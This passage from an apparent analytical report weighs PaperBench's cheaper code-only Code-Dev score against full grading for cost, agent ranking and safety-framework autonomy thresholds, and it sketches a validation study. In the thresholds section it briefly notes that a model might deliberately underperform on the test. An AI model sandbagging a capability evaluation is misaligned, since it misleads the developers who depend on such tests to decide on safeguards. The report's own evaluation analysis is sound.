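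Collapsed grading reduces the judge's decisions by giving each branch below a chosen depth in the rubric a single score between 0 and 1, instead of grading its leaves separately. Starace and colleagues cut the cost of grading one submission to a tenth with only a slight loss of accuracy, but they call the result preliminary and found that the method performed unsatisfactorily in other cases. Collapsed grading would have saved 13% of the total cost in 2025. At 2026 prices it would save about 70%, nearly as much as Code-Dev, and the score would still include execution and results. Testing it on more submissions seems more worthwhile than refining the code-only score.

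A developer could also combine several of these ways of saving money. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a method for dividing a budget among cheap measures that differ in price and accuracy, with more going to the expensive ones as the budget grows. The method requires data on how the measures vary together, which nobody has published for PaperBench.

### Which uses suit a code-only score?

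Code-Dev is most useful for catching regressions while a team develops an agent. The team compares two versions of the same system, with the same judge and papers, so an error in the overall level of the scores mostly cancels out. Hu and colleagues used it this way to measure how much ReproAgent's score fell when they removed each of its two main sources of information. Fully grading their 80 runs at GPT-5.4's price would have cost about $3,300, compared with $500 for code alone. The drops were far larger than random error would explain. If each version's score has a standard error of 0.8 points, as o1's did, a difference of less than about two points could easily be chance.

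A steady Code-Dev score doesn't show that the agent's code still runs. For instance, removing the debugging stage from AutoReproduce hardly changed its alignment score but made its results much worse. A team should therefore run each submission's script in a clean environment for a few minutes, even if no judge grades the output. This catches missing software and wrong file paths, two of the most common faults.

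Code-Dev works best as a first round for ranking agents. In 2025, average code scores put nearly all pairs of agents in the same order as their full scores, though mainly because the agents earned most of their full-test points on code. A developer choosing among five agents could run Code-Dev on all of them and the full test on the best two. At the 2026 prices for AiScientist, this would cost about $3,390, compared with $5,380 for the full test on all five. At 2025 prices, the saving would have been only 15%. A gap of ten points or more on Code-Dev is probably a safe reason to drop an agent, provided that neither agent was built or tuned for the code score, but a gap of two or three points, like the one between the leading models in Qwen's table, is too small.

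Code-Dev is a poor way to estimate a full score. Someone who needs a full score should run the full test on as many papers as the budget allows and report the uncertainty. If only Code-Dev results are available, it is better to publish them as Code-Dev scores than to convert them to full scores with the 2025 line.

### Research-autonomy thresholds

The most serious use of PaperBench is in safety frameworks, the policies in which AI developers commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. Starace and colleagues suggest using it to measure model autonomy for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, autonomous capabilities for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and machine-learning research ability for Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A developer could wrongly conclude that a model has reached such a threshold or that it hasn't, and the two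 errors have very different consequences.

A false alarm means treating a model as able to do research unaided when it isn't. The developer might then delay a release, tighten security and pay for further tests. These steps can be expensive, but the developer can reverse the decision after a full evaluation, which costs at most a few thousand dollars for an agent like AiScientist.

If the test result is falsely reassuring, the developer treats a capable model as though it were below the threshold. The developer might then release the model, or use it widely inside the company, without the safeguards the framework requires. If the model speeds up the development of more capable systems, or someone steals its poorly protected weights, a later test can't undo the harm.

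Precautions are worth taking once the probability that the model is over the threshold exceeds F / (F + L), where L is the loss from false reassurance and F is the loss from a false alarm. If L is 20 times F, that probability is just under 5%. In that case, a test is useful for ruling out danger only if it rarely misses a capable model.

A low Code-Dev score gives some reassurance, since an agent can't run experiments that it hasn't written. But the score may be low for reasons other than a lack of ability. For example, o1's code score with BasicAgent was less than half its score with IterativeAgent. Short runs or an overly strict judge could also lower the score. Starace and colleagues add that a model might deliberately underperform, which they leave for future work.

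An agent that writes excellent code may or may not get its experiments to work, so a high Code-Dev score is inconclusive. Several models now score above 80%, and a developer using Code-Dev as a screen would have to run the full test on all of them, so the screen would save nothing. The full test costs too little to justify replacing it for a decision this important. Even a low score on the full test is weak evidence of safety if the agent failed over something trivial, so the developer should also check why the experiments failed.

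### A study that could validate Code-Dev

An adequate study would run many agents on both tests under the same conditions and publish every score. The most useful result would be the correlation, across agents, between scores on the two tests, since Code-Dev is best suited to choosing and tracking agents.

The outcome should not be the full score, because code is part of it. It should be the combined score on the other two kinds of requirement:

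(wE·E + wR·R) / (wE + wR)

With the approximate shares fitted earlier (0.33 for execution and 0.12 for results), o1 with IterativeAgent would score 3.3% on this measure. The study should use each rubric's actual weights. The predictor should come from a separate Code-Dev run, so that one lucky run can't raise both scores.

A single fixed version of a current model should grade everything, since changing the judge could by itself create a correlation. Human experts should also grade a sample from each part of the score range. Starace and colleagues estimate that expert grading costs about $1,200 a submission, so grading 20 would cost about $24,000.

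The number of agents depends on how precise the answer has to be. If the true correlation is about 0.8, and the target is a 95% interval that stays above 0.6, Fisher's method gives

1.96 / √(n − 3) ≤ 1.099 − 0.693

where 1.099 and 0.693 are the z values for 0.8 and 0.6. The smallest n that satisfies this is 27, for an interval of 0.60 to 0.90. In practical terms, for two agents picked at random, the one with the better code score would also be better at execution and results between 70% and 86% of the time. The 27 agents should use 27 different models, as far as possible, because nine models with three scaffolds each would contain much less independent information. They should also include plenty of strong agents, since the old data say little about code scores above 70%.

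Each agent needs at least two runs per paper on each test to measure random error and correct for it. Beyond two runs, money is better spent on more agents. At AiScientist's prices with GLM-5, two runs of both tests for 27 agents would cost about $71,000, nearly three-quarters of it for grading. GPUs could add about $52,000 at $2 an hour. For comparison, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* puts the cost at roughly $40,000 for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks with one run per agent.

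The same runs would show how long code-only runs take and whether an agent's score on the code component matches its Code-Dev score. Including several agents before and after a major change would test whether gains on code carry over to working experiments.

A better estimate of the between-paper correlation would need more papers, not more agents. Estimating a correlation of about 0.5 to within even 0.2 takes 57 papers. OpenAI keeps a held-out set of papers for internal use, so it may be able to supply some of the extra papers without writing new rubrics.
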